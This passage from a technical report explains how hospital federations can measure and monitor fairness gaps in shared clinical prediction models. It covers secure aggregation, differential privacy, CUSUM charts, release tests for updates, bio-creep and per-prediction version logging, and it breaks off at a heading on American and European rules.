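A shared model exposes every hospital to the same fault. Suppose that any version has a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If 50 hospitals use separate versions that fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will develop a fault. If they all use the same model, the chance is only 2%, but a fault would affect all 50 hospitals at once. The expected number of affected hospitals is one in both cases. With separate versions, a fault is more likely to occur somewhere, but its harm stays local. A fault in a shared model is rarer and produces far more cases from which to detect it.

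Hatherley and Sparrow also warn that a single model may work well only for the largest group of patients, or for no group at all. A hospital that mainly treats a minority group might therefore do better with its own version, even though it would be harder to check.

### The lack of a documented case

Neither Hatherley and colleagues nor Bak and colleagues cite a real case in which a federated model kept learning in use, became biased, and harmed patients while the bias went unnoticed because no one could inspect all the data. The federated experiments described earlier are not such cases, because they used stored data and could not harm anyone.

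The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because few federated models may be in routine use and a bias that no one has detected would not be reported. But without reported cases, no one can say that such harm is already happening.

A convincing case would need performance figures for each patient group at launch and after later updates, and evidence that the growing gap between groups had affected patients' care. Researchers would also have to show that pooled records would have revealed the problem sooner, which is difficult because many hospitals do not examine the data they already have. If the federation used secure aggregation, the server would have no individual updates to examine, so the investigation would depend on whether each hospital had kept copies of the updates it sent and was willing to share them.

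## Measuring group performance across hospitals without pooling records

Hospitals in a federation can measure a fairness gap across all their patients by sharing counts instead of records. Each hospital runs the current model on its own patients and counts, for each group, how many had the condition and how many of those the model flagged. The server then adds up the counts. In the invented example below, three hospitals audit the same model.

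| | Group A: flagged/cases | Group B: flagged/cases | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 255/300 (85%) | 34/40 (85%) | 0 |
| Hospital 2 | 170/200 (85%) | 21/30 (70%) | 15 |
| Hospital 3 | 85/100 (85%) | 15/30 (50%) | 35 |
| All three | 510/600 (85%) | 70/100 (70%) | 15 |

The pooled gap across all the hospitals' patients is 15 points, while the local gap ranges from zero at the first hospital to 35 points at the third. If the hospitals send their counts openly, the people running the server can see that the model misses half of group B's cases at the third hospital. With secure aggregation, where random masks cancel in the sum, the server receives only the totals in the last row. The people running it can then calculate that the model detects 70% of group B's cases overall, but not that it detects only 50% at the third hospital.

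The third hospital can still discover that it is unusual. Once the server publishes the totals, the hospital can subtract its own counts and find that the model flagged 55 of the other 70 cases in group B, or 79%. The model flagged 50% of the hospital's own group B cases. There are only 30 of these, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 33% to 67%, but even the top of that range is well below 79%.

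Some other measures need only a few more numbers. Specificity needs the same two counts for patients without the condition. For calibration, each hospital adds up the predicted risks in a group and counts the events. If the predicted risks for group B add up to 60 across the federation and 75 patients had the event, the model underestimates the group's risk. The AUC is harder to calculate because it compares every sick patient with every healthy one, including patients at different hospitals. An average of the hospitals' own AUCs can therefore be wrong.

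The hospitals must agree on the model version, the threshold, the period, and the definitions of the condition and the groups. Their counts will contain any errors in their records, including the undiagnosed cases and wrongly recorded race described earlier. A patient who visits two hospitals may also be counted twice, which is easier to notice with pooled records.

The hospitals must also decide which groups to count before they start. Two sexes, five age bands and six racial groups make 60 combinations, and an audit of sensitivity needs two counts for each, or 120 in total. These are easy to add up, but many will be tiny. An analyst with pooled records could search for an unexpected group with poor results, whereas a federation needs a new round of counting each time it defines a new group.

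### When local and pooled gaps disagree

A pooled gap can be zero even when every hospital has a large gap, or large even when no hospital has one. The table gives an example of each.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposite gaps** | | | |
| Hospital 1 | 85/100 (85%) | 70/100 (70%) | 15 |
| Hospital 2 | 70/100 (70%) | 85/100 (85%) | −15 |
| Pooled | 155/200 (77.5%) | 155/200 (77.5%) | 0 |
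| **No local gap** | | | |
| Hospital 1 | 162/180 (90%) | 18/20 (90%) | 0 |
| Hospital 2 | 12/20 (60%) | 108/180 (60%) | 0 |
| Pooled | 174/200 (87%) | 126/200 (63%) | 24 |

In the first case, the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out. In the second case, the model works badly for everyone at the second hospital, which treats 90% of group B's cases.

*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives extreme examples of both cases using bank loans. If a model approves only men at one bank and only women at another, men and women can have the same overall approval rate. Now suppose two banks are the same size, and 90% of customers are women at the first and 90% are men at the second. If the model rejects everyone at the first bank and approves everyone at the second, each bank treats men and women the same, but overall 90% of men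 get a loan and only 10% of women do.

The pooled gap in sensitivity can be split into two parts:

pooled gap = Σ ½(aₖ + bₖ) × (local gap at hospital k) + Σ (aₖ − bₖ) × (average of the two groups' sensitivities at hospital k)

where aₖ is the share of group A's cases that hospital k treats and bₖ is the same share for group B. The first part comes from gaps within hospitals. The second comes from one group having more of its cases at hospitals where the model does badly. In the three-hospital example, the first part is 12.9 points and the second is 2.1. In the example with no local gaps, the second part accounts for all 24 points.

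If every hospital treats the same share of both groups' cases, the second part is zero, so a model with no local gaps has no pooled gap either. Hamman and Dutta give more general conditions under which local or pooled fairness guarantees the other. Hospitals usually can't rely on these conditions because their patients differ, as in the Florida surgical study.

The two parts need different repairs. A gap within a hospital suggests that the model handles the groups differently, or that the hospital records their cases differently. A gap between hospitals may come from an old scanner or a laboratory method that makes the model worse for everyone at one hospital, and retraining the model to treat the groups alike wouldn't correct that. The pooled gap still matters when no hospital has a gap of its own, because patients in group B still have more missed cases.

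Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, argue that a hospital network needs both local and global fairness, partly because American law requires the network to be fair to everyone it serves. Their definition sets one limit for the pooled gap and a separate limit for each hospital's gap. Forcing a model to meet these limits can reduce its accuracy, as they also show, but measuring both gaps does not.

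### Calculating the pooled gap from masked numbers

FairFed, the training method that gives more weight to hospitals with a typical fairness measure, has to calculate the pooled gap in every round. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021) designed the calculation so that the server never receives any one hospital's figures.

The hospitals first use secure aggregation to find the total number of cases in each group, and the server sends these totals back to them. Each hospital then calculates a single number. Written in terms of counts, the formula is

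mₖ = (flagged cases in group B at hospital k / all cases in group B) − (flagged cases in group A at hospital k / all cases in group A)

The server adds these numbers, again using secure aggregation, and the sum is the pooled gap. For the three hospitals in the first example, the calculation is as follows.

| | Group B term | Group A term | mₖ (points) | Local gap, B minus A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
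| Hospital 1 | 34/100 | 255/600 | −8.5 | 0 |
| Hospital 2 | 21/100 | 170/600 | −7.3 | −15 |
| Hospital 3 | 15/100 | 85/600 | +0.8 | −35 |
| Sum | 70/100 | 510/600 | −15 | |

The hospital with the worst gap is the only one with a positive number, because each number depends on how many of each group's cases the hospital treats as well as on how the model performs there. Even without the masks, these numbers alone would not show where the problem was.

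The calculation reveals the pooled gap to the server and the hospitals, but not the sensitivity in each group. A gap of 15 points could mean 85% and 70%, or 35% and 20%, so hospitals can't tell whether the model is good enough for each group. Summing each group's flagged cases separately would be better for an audit, and requires one more masked number.

FairFed also calculates the absolute difference between each hospital's local gap and the pooled gap, and the server gets the average of these differences. This average could reveal opposite gaps that cancel when pooled. In the earlier example, the pooled gap was zero but each hospital's gap was 15 points away from it, so the average would be 15 points. That would show that local gaps existed, but not which hospital had which gap.

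Chance also increases this average. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% for everyone, and a hospital has 100 cases from group A and 30 from group B. Chance alone will produce a measured gap of almost 7 points on average, in one direction or the other. A federation of small hospitals would therefore have a large average distance even with a fair model.

Ezzeldin and colleagues tested FairFed as a way to train fairer models, not as an audit. In their test closest to health care, the model used data from wearable sensors to predict daily stress in nurses at a Los Angeles hospital, with each of three groups of nursing staff treated as a separate participant in the federation. The gap in sensitivity between women and men fell from 20 points to less than half a point, but the model was right only 56% of the time. These results do not affect the calculation of the pooled gap, because it is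 exact arithmetic.

### Auditing a model that its owner keeps secret

These calculations work only if each hospital can run the model itself. But a company may refuse to hand over its model, and a hospital may refuse to send the company its records. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) describes software that lets the two sides audit the model anyway.

Each side splits its data into random pieces, called secret shares, and gives them to several servers. Suppose a hospital wants to hide the number 85, using arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000. It picks two pieces at random, 400 and 900, then sets the third to 785 so that they add up to 2,085, which wraps to 85. The first server gets 400 and 900, the second gets 900 and 785, and the third gets 785 and 400. Each server lacks one piece, and without it every number from 0 to 999 remains equally likely. But any two servers that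 collude can recover the number.

The servers can add and multiply hidden numbers without putting the pieces together. They run the model on the hidden records, which gives them three hidden values for each patient. Each value is 1 or 0 and records whether the patient has the disease, was flagged by the model or belongs to the group. The product is 1 only if all three are true, so the sum of the products is the number of patients in the group with the disease whom the model flagged. The servers send their pieces of each group's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to the investigator, who combines them to get the rates without the servers learning them.

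The results are the same as in an ordinary audit, but the calculation takes longer. Pentyala and colleagues timed it on a simple credit-scoring model, using 200 people, and on a neural network that recognises emotions in faces, using 56 images.

| Who does the computing | Credit model | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| Three servers that follow the rules | 1.7 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Three servers, of which one may cheat | 6.4 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
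| The two sides themselves, following the rules | 3.4 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| The two sides themselves, either of which may cheat | 4 minutes | 11.9 hours |

In the slowest test, running the network on hidden images took more than 99% of the time, and calculating the fairness measure took less than four minutes. The researchers expect the time to grow in proportion to the number of images, so an audit of 1,000 images would take about nine minutes in the fastest setting and almost nine days in the slowest.

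A federation can avoid most of this overhead because its hospitals already have the model, so they can run it on their own records and encrypt only the results. PrivFair is more useful for commercial models such as Epic's deterioration index, if the company agrees to take part. But it was designed for one investigator with one set of records, so a group of hospitals would have to extend it to combine their data. The audit also covers only the version the company supplies. If the model changes every month, a result from March is weak evidence about the version in use in June.

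### Noise and small groups

Exact totals can reveal something about a single patient, even if nobody can see the counts behind them. Suppose the server reports that the model flagged 70 of the 100 people in group B who have the disease, and a week later reports 70 of 101. Anyone who knows that only one member of the group was tested that week can infer that this person has the disease and that the model missed it. In *PrivFairFL*, Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues (2022) criticise FairFed for leaving such totals unprotected.

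Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each published count. A privacy parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 2.7 when ε is 1. The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a standard deviation of √2/ε.

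At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 patients. If a group has 100 cases and that number is public, noise in the number flagged shifts the group's sensitivity by about 14 percentage points. The table compares this noise with ordinary chance variation in a group whose true sensitivity is 70%. All figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Cases in the group | Chance variation | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Noise at ε = 1 |
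|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 | 47 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

With ε = 1 and 100 cases, the noise hardly matters because chance variation is much larger. With ε = 0.1, the noise is large enough to hide a real gap between groups. In the three-hospital example, the model flagged 70 of group B's 100 cases. About one time in nine, the noise would raise that count to 85 or more, and the gap with group A would seem to disappear. Strong privacy protection therefore makes bias hardest to detect in small groups, whose members are also the easiest to identify from exact counts.

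If ten hospitals each add their own noise, the standard deviation of the noise in the total is √10 times what it would be if noise were added once, or about 45 patients instead of 14 at ε = 0.1. In PrivFairFL, the servers create the noise while the numbers are still hidden and add it once to each total. This keeps the standard deviation at 14 however many hospitals take part, and no server learns the exact total.

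Pentyala and colleagues also use hidden counts to plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for each group at 1,001 thresholds, which lets them estimate each group's AUC closely. They add noise with the same ε at every threshold and describe the whole plot as protected at that level. That seems too optimistic, because every patient contributes to the counts at all 1,001 thresholds, so the privacy loss adds up unless the noise is much larger. An audit at a single threshold avoids this problem.

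Repeated audits weaken privacy in the same way. If the same patients appear in twelve monthly audits, each with ε = 0.1, their total ε is 1.2. A hospital could include only new patients each month, which keeps each patient's total at 0.1 but leaves fewer cases in each audit. The guarantee in PrivFairFL covers one record rather than one person, so a patient with several admissions has weaker protection.

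*You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) studies federations of phones, where each phone reports its owner's group and how well the model works for that person. The phone adds noise before it sends anything. It sometimes deliberately reports the wrong group, and when it does, it also replaces the performance score with a neutral value. It then randomises the score as well. The server can't determine whether any single report is true, but it can correct the averages because the rate at which phones change their answers is known.

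The method needs very many phones. With two groups of equal size and ε = 1.86, 100,000 phones are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the measured gap is within 10 points of the true one. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 point takes ten million phones. These guarantees are conservative, and the errors in a simulated deployment were smaller.

Small groups are especially hard to measure accurately. Suppose 1,000 phones each have a 75% chance of reporting their owner's group correctly, and 100 of the owners belong to a minority. About 75 of those 100 owners' phones will report the minority group, but so will about 225 phones whose owners belong to the majority. Only about a quarter of the phones that report the minority group will belong to its members. Juarez and Korolova found that errors grew rapidly for groups that made up less than 1% of participants.

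This approach could suit smartwatches, but it is a poor choice for a few dozen hospitals. A hospital already knows its patients' groups and outcomes, so it can calculate exact counts and add noise only at the end.

### Looking for change at each hospital

A federation can look for changes at each hospital or across all of them. Suppose ten hospitals each have 30 cases from a group, and the model's sensitivity for the group is 80%. The measured sensitivity will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 points at a single hospital and 2 points across all ten. If sensitivity falls to 50% at one hospital, the fall is obvious in that hospital's results, but the combined figure drops by only 3 points, which could be chance. If it falls to 70% at every hospital, the drop is clear in the combined figure, but no single hospital could be sure of it.

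Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared the two approaches in a simulation. Their model uses breast MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a tumour. They treated four sources of scans as four hospitals, artificially altered the model's predicted probabilities, and tested whether each new batch of predictions differed from a reference set.

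| Monitoring | Changed batches detected | False alarms in unchanged batches | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, all sites together | 55% | 7% | 0.671 |
| Each site, compared with its own past data | 86% | 14% | 0.774 |
| Each site, compared with all sites' past data | 90% | 35% | 0.723 |
| Each site, compared with its first batch in use | 66% | 20% | 0.685 |
| Each site, with a reference that adapts over time | 82% | 21% | 0.743 |

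Every site-level method had a better F1 score, which combines the share of changes detected with the share of alarms that were real, than central monitoring. But central monitoring had the fewest false alarms, so a hospital network that preferred to avoid them could reasonably rank the methods differently. Sites that used past data from all the sites had a high rate of false alarms, which is unsurprising because a hospital with unusual patients will differ from the average even when nothing has changed.

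The study measured drift in the model's outputs, but it did not test whether predictions became less accurate or compare fairness across patient groups. It had only about 300 test patients, including 18 at the smallest site, and two sites had reference sets of 11 and 14 patients. Repeating the simulations hundreds of times doesn't make up for having so few patients. The results support monitoring each hospital separately for sudden changes, and a fairness audit could benefit from the same approach if each hospital had enough cases.

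Rafael-Palou and colleagues also calculated the share of sites that detected a change at the same time. Hospitals could do the same for fairness gaps, each sending only a yes or no. With secure aggregation, the server could count how many hospitals had found a growing gap, say three of twenty, without identifying them. Each of the three would know that two others had the same problem, and could offer to investigate it together.

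### Sending the model to the hospitals

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform that tests one model at many hospitals by sending it to each of them. The organisers of a test supply three software packages, which prepare the data, run the model and calculate the performance measures. Each hospital runs them on its own computers and returns only the results. According to MLCommons, the organisation behind the platform, all participants then receive the combined results.

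Sharing only performance figures exposes patients to less risk than federated training, because a few figures reveal far less than an update to millions of parameters. A hospital can also disconnect from the network during the test and inspect the results before sending them. The model's owner takes a different risk, since the model has to leave the company. In August 2026 MedPerf became available on Google Cloud's confidential computing service, which isolates a program while it runs. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that running tests this way exposes neither the patient data nor the model's code.

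The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on scans, used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, report that the models did well on average, but the worst results revealed failures on particular kinds of data. An average over all the sites would have hidden these failures, just as the pooled figure hid the third hospital's 50%. MLCommons says MedPerf has since supported a large study of patients treated for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

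MedPerf still leaves much of the work to the organisers and the hospitals. Users in the early projects complained of thin documentation, and organisers had to check by hand whether a model suited a dataset because they knew too little about the data. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) points out that each test needs administrative approval and its own data-preparation software, so MedPerf offers no complete way to translate hospitals' records into a common format. It also can't train models, so a federation would have to use it alongside its training system.

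A fairness audit would require the data-preparation software to extract each patient's group and the last package to return separate counts by group. This is a small change to the software, but it depends on hospitals having reliable records of race and other characteristics.

The tumour challenge is the closest of these examples to an audit in a real hospital network. But it tested competition entries, not a model that doctors were using, and its published summary gives no results by patient group. The private fairness methods have even less clinical evidence. PrivFair's tests used credit scores and faces, and PrivFairFL's used data on advertising and film ratings. The necessary parts exist, but none of this work shows a federation measuring fairness gaps in a clinical model over successive updates.

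Hospitals could also keep a fixed set of test patients and run every new version of the model on them, which makes it easier to detect a change in a small group. Suppose the old version finds 32 of 40 cases in group B and the new version finds 26. If each version was tested on different patients, a difference this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. If both were tested on the same patients, and the new version missed six cases that the old one found without finding any new ones, it would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

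Each hospital would have to keep its test patients out of training, or the model could do well on them because it had learned from their records. If developers repeatedly choose the version with the best results on the same patients, they will also end up with a model that suits those patients better than new ones. A public test set avoids privacy problems, and two of MedPerf's pilot studies used public data, but the patients in such a set may not resemble those at any of the hospitals.

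A fixed test set can only detect changes in the model. If a new drug reaches one group first, as in the earlier example, the test patients' records and outcomes stay the same, and so does the measured gap. To find that kind of bias, hospitals have to keep adding recent patients and wait for their outcomes.

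## Deciding when to raise an alarm and whether to release an update

Once hospitals can measure a fairness gap, they need rules for deciding when a model's figures have changed enough to investigate and whether a proposed update may replace the current version. The check an update must pass is called a release test. A hospital learns how a model in use is performing only as new patients arrive, and by then any harm has already begun. Before releasing an update, it can compare the old and new versions on the same patients, while no doctor has yet acted on the new version's predictions.

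### Adding up small changes

If a hospital tests each month's figures separately, it can miss a gap that grows slowly, because no single month looks unusual. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the monthly excesses instead. For a growing gap, the formula is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gₜ − μ − k)

where gₜ is the gap in month t, μ is the gap at launch, and k is an allowance for small fluctuations. The sum starts at zero, and staff investigate when it passes a limit, h. It can't fall below zero, so a run of good months doesn't hide a later deterioration.

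Suppose a large federation has a 5-percentage-point gap in sensitivity at launch. It confirms about 1,000 cases a month in the majority group and 110 in the minority group, so the monthly gap has a standard deviation of about 4 points from chance alone. The hospitals set k at 2 points and h at 16.

| Month | Gap (points) | Gap − 5 − 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | +3 | 3 |
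| 3 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | +5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | +3 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | +5 | 13 |
| 7 | 11 | +4 | 17 |

The sum passed the limit in month 7. The largest monthly gap, 12 points, was less than two standard deviations above 5, so a check with a two-standard-deviation threshold would have missed the change.

If the gap never changes and the monthly figures are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 28 years. A lasting increase of 4 points takes about eight months to detect. Raising h to 20 reduces false alarms to about one every 78 years but adds two months to the detection time.

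The chart detects an increase more slowly when there are fewer cases. With 11 minority cases a month instead of 110, the standard deviation would be about 12 points. If the hospitals raised k and h in proportion, they would need about four years to detect the same 4-point increase.

### CUSUM on mammograms and in intensive care

In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) tested the chart on a model that reads mammograms. They trained the model on 217,672 images from Emory University and counted an image as positive if radiologists had rated it suspicious or worse. They then drew 200 batches of 1,000 images at random and tracked the model's overall sensitivity. From batch 101 onwards, they added images from a group in which the model had performed poorly.

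In one test, the share of images from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women rose by 30 percentage points, from less than 1%. The chart raised one false alarm before the change and a correct alarm one batch after it. In another test, the researchers added images from women aged 80 or over. The chart took two batches to detect that change and raised four false alarms.

The images were real, but the drift was simulated by changing only the mix of patients. This was not fairness drift, because the model did not become less accurate within any group, and a separate chart for each group would have had nothing to detect. The change was far more abrupt than most hospitals would see. The dataset contained only 67 positive images from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, and the model's lower sensitivity for them was not statistically significant. The study shows that CUSUM can quickly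 detect a large drop in overall sensitivity, but it does not show that CUSUM can detect a growing gap in sensitivity between groups.

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, applied the chart to a fairness gap in their model BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. For circulatory failure, its AUC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. They calculated this gap for successive 18-day periods. In one period it reached 0.311, and the chart's sum rose to 0.231, just over the limit of 0.225, before falling again.

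The researchers think the alarm probably reflected small numbers rather than a lasting change. The pilot followed 64 women over 114 days, or about ten in each period. Most hospitals would face the same problem if they monitored gaps this way.

### When many tests run at once

If ten hospitals each check six patient groups on three measures every month, they run 2,160 tests a year (10 × 6 × 3 × 12). At the usual 5% significance level, about 108 of those tests will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. Staff would have about nine false alarms to investigate every month, and might stop taking alarms seriously.

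The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has to meet a level of about 0.002%, which limits the chance of even one false alarm in a year to 5%. But real changes then take much longer to detect. To detect the fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% in the earlier example, the hospital would need about 430 confirmed cases instead of 137, which would take more than 21 years instead of nearly seven.

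A less severe approach limits the share of alarms that are false. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends two such methods, SAFFRON and e-BH, for hospitals that run many monitors. If a network sets the limit at 10% and gets 30 alarms in a year, it should expect about three to be false. Hospitals can apply SAFFRON to each result as it arrives, which suits a model they check every month. Detection is still slower than with an uncorrected 5% test.

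Hospitals can also wait for a second alarm in the following month. If the monthly results are independent, this reduces the 108 false alarms to about five, but hospitals also take longer to detect real changes. If a real fall has a one-in-three chance of triggering an alarm in any month, the first alarm takes three months on average, and two in a row take twelve.

Running fewer tests avoids many false alarms. The ten hospitals could combine their counts, as described in the previous section, and test one measure in six groups every quarter. They would then run 24 tests a year and expect about one false alarm, but combined counts can hide a fall in the measure at a single hospital.

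For large groups, even a trivial change can be statistically significant, so Dolin and colleagues define deterioration as a fall larger than a tolerance that the hospital sets in advance. But to show that a 10-point fall exceeded a 5-point tolerance, the hospital would need about 610 cases, compared with 137 without a tolerance, so a tolerance is of little use for small groups.

False alarms matter less if the first response takes little effort. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest one threshold for a warning and a higher one for action. After a warning, staff could rerun the model on a fixed set of test patients and check whether a laboratory or record system had changed. A sudden, large drop in a diagnostic tool's performance might justify suspending it at once, while a small, gradual drop could wait for the next planned recalibration.

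### A release test for each update

Suppose a federation sets three conditions for releasing an update. In every patient group, sensitivity must be at least 75%, no more than 2 percentage points below the current version's, and no more than 2 percentage points below the original version's.

| Sensitivity | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 85% | 80% |
| Current version | 88% | 79% |
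| Proposed update | 90% | 77% |

If group A has 90% of the cases, the update raises overall sensitivity from 87.1% to 88.7%, so it would pass a test of overall sensitivity alone. For group B, the update's sensitivity meets the minimum and is only 2 points below the current version's, but the update fails because its sensitivity is 3 points below the original version's.

Setting conditions on each group's sensitivity is safer than only limiting the gap between groups, because an update could meet that limit by making the model worse for group A. The federation would need similar conditions for specificity, because a model that flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity.

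These percentages are estimates, so the federation must also decide who has the burden of proof. Suppose an update's true sensitivity for group B is 80%. The developers would need about 440 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of showing that it is above the 75% minimum. If they must prove that an update is safe, they will often fail for small groups, and those patients may be left with an outdated model. If the hospitals must instead prove that it is harmful, bad updates will pass for the same groups. Requiring proof of safety seems better when the current version still works well, because waiting then does little harm.

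Comparing two versions takes fewer cases when both run on the same patients. If the versions are equally sensitive and disagree on 6% of cases, about 150 cases give an 80% chance of ruling out a drop in sensitivity of more than 5 percentage points. The fixed test set described in the previous section suits this comparison, but the federation also needs recent patients whose outcomes are known.

Recent outcomes are also imperfect evidence, because the current version's alerts may have changed them. Using outcomes from patients whose clinicians don't see the score would avoid this problem where withholding it is acceptable.

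An update that passes these tests can run on incoming patients' data without showing its predictions to doctors. This silent trial can reveal faults that tests on stored data would miss, such as an input that arrives in the wrong units. It can also show whether the update flags far fewer patients in one group. A short trial provides little evidence about missed cases in small groups, and, as noted earlier, a silent trial can't reveal a feedback loop.

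Finally, the hospitals should keep the previous version of the model, along with its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs, so that they can reverse an update. They should agree in advance which results would lead them to do so. Rollback works only while the previous version still suits current patients. That version may no longer be safe if a laboratory has since replaced the test it relies on.

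### How small losses add up

If a release test allows sensitivity for a group to fall by 2 percentage points from the previous version, an update that lowers it by 1 point will pass. Ten such updates in a row would all pass, but they would lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one.

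Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in medical software. An update could lose up to 5 points of sensitivity or specificity if the other improved. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from version to version. In another, the proposed versions first improved steadily and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the model's final sensitivity.

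| Each update had to be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing updates only with the latest version allowed a loss of 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing them only with the original version prevented most of that loss, but in the second simulation it allowed the model to lose much of its earlier improvement. Comparing them with every approved version worked in both simulations.

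The release test above compares each update with both the latest version and the original, but it can still miss a gradual decline that follows an improvement. Suppose updates raise sensitivity for a group from 80% to 90%, and later updates then reduce it by 1 point each. With a margin of 2 points, every update passes both comparisons until sensitivity reaches 78%. The federation can detect this decline earlier by also comparing each update with the version that has performed best for each group.

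Comparing each update with more earlier versions slows approval. When Feng and colleagues simulated a series of large improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753 when updates were compared with every approved version and 0.771 when they were compared with only the latest one. The stricter policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a set period. It gives developers a fixed allowance for error, and each test uses part of it until that test drops out of the period. The researchers found that no such policy could control errors indefinitely without delaying good updates, and they suggested a full expert review every couple of years.

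The guarantees also depend on patients staying much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the old and new versions kept changing, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a model that was never updated. This is a serious limit for continual learning, since developers update models largely because patients and care change. The simulations did not compare patient groups, although the same rules could be applied to each group's figures.

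### Reusing the same test patients

Developers who keep testing on the same patients can end up with a model that works better for those patients than for new ones.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately tried to produce such a model. The original model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes and tested each on the same 100 patients at a 10% significance level. At least one harmful change passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

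This simulation is close to a worst case because most developers are not trying to cheat. But the simulated developer learned only whether each change had passed, and developers who see detailed results for every group could fit the test set faster without meaning to.

One protection is to tell the developer only whether each update passed or failed, and to apply a stricter threshold. The threshold has to account for every version the developer might have proposed. The second proposal may depend on whether the first passed, and the third on the results of the first two, so three rounds allow 1 + 2 + 4, or seven, possible versions. Twelve monthly updates allow 4,095. Dividing the permitted error equally among them all would make it very hard for even a good update to pass.

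Feng and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error moves to later tests. Developers can also describe in advance exactly how they plan to retrain the model, and updates closer to that plan need less correction. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 patients, an average of two updates passed with the ordinary correction and 5.5 with the best new method. The final AUCs were 0.75 and 0.80, respectively.

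In a federation, a separate party could hold the test results and tell the developers only whether an update had passed. This would protect the test set but make a failed update harder to repair, because the developers wouldn't know which patient group the update performed worse for. Hospitals could instead replace some of the test patients regularly, though this would make comparisons with old versions less exact.

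### Recording which version made each prediction

To investigate a missed diagnosis, a hospital has to know which version of the model was in use. If the model is updated monthly, patients seen in March and May may have received predictions from different versions. Without a record of which version made each prediction, staff can't tell whether an update caused a rise in missed cases or whether restoring an earlier version would help.

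Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard log that creates a record each time a model runs. Each record has nine fields: a header with the time and a unique identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, intermediate results, the output, the outcome, and any feedback. Hospitals can add the outcome weeks later. A version number may not be enough for a model that changes continuously, so the log can also store a snapshot of the model's state.

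The researchers tried MedLog in four pilots in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States, which together produced more than three million records. In Bern, they used the log to find a dangerous weakness in BEACON. Among records made within eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors could have found the low score reassuring, although it reflected old data. If one group of patients is tested less often, this weakness would affect that group more, but the researchers did not check for this.

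The log also showed a possible feedback loop. In the four hours after a circulatory alarm, 74% of patients had a lactate test, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. Doctors may have ordered the tests because of the alarms, or because they noticed the deterioration themselves. Either way, developers who retrain on these records need to know about the alarms, since they may have influenced which patients have recent results.

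Large logs can reveal errors in small groups of predictions. At Mount Sinai in New York, a model was used to predict which patients would miss appointments. It predicted that 31.7% of evening patients would miss theirs, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error hardly affected the overall results. Women's health appointments accounted for 42.2% of evening visits but only 5.9% of visits at other times.

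Keeping every record takes a lot of storage and creates privacy risks. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies, and keeping detailed records for only some cases. If a hospital keeps a random sample, it should keep a larger share of records from small groups, or it may lose the cases it needs for a fairness check. In a federation, the log should also show which hospitals contributed to each version of the model. Under secure aggregation, each hospital would have to keep a copy of its own updates.

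### American and European rules in December 2026

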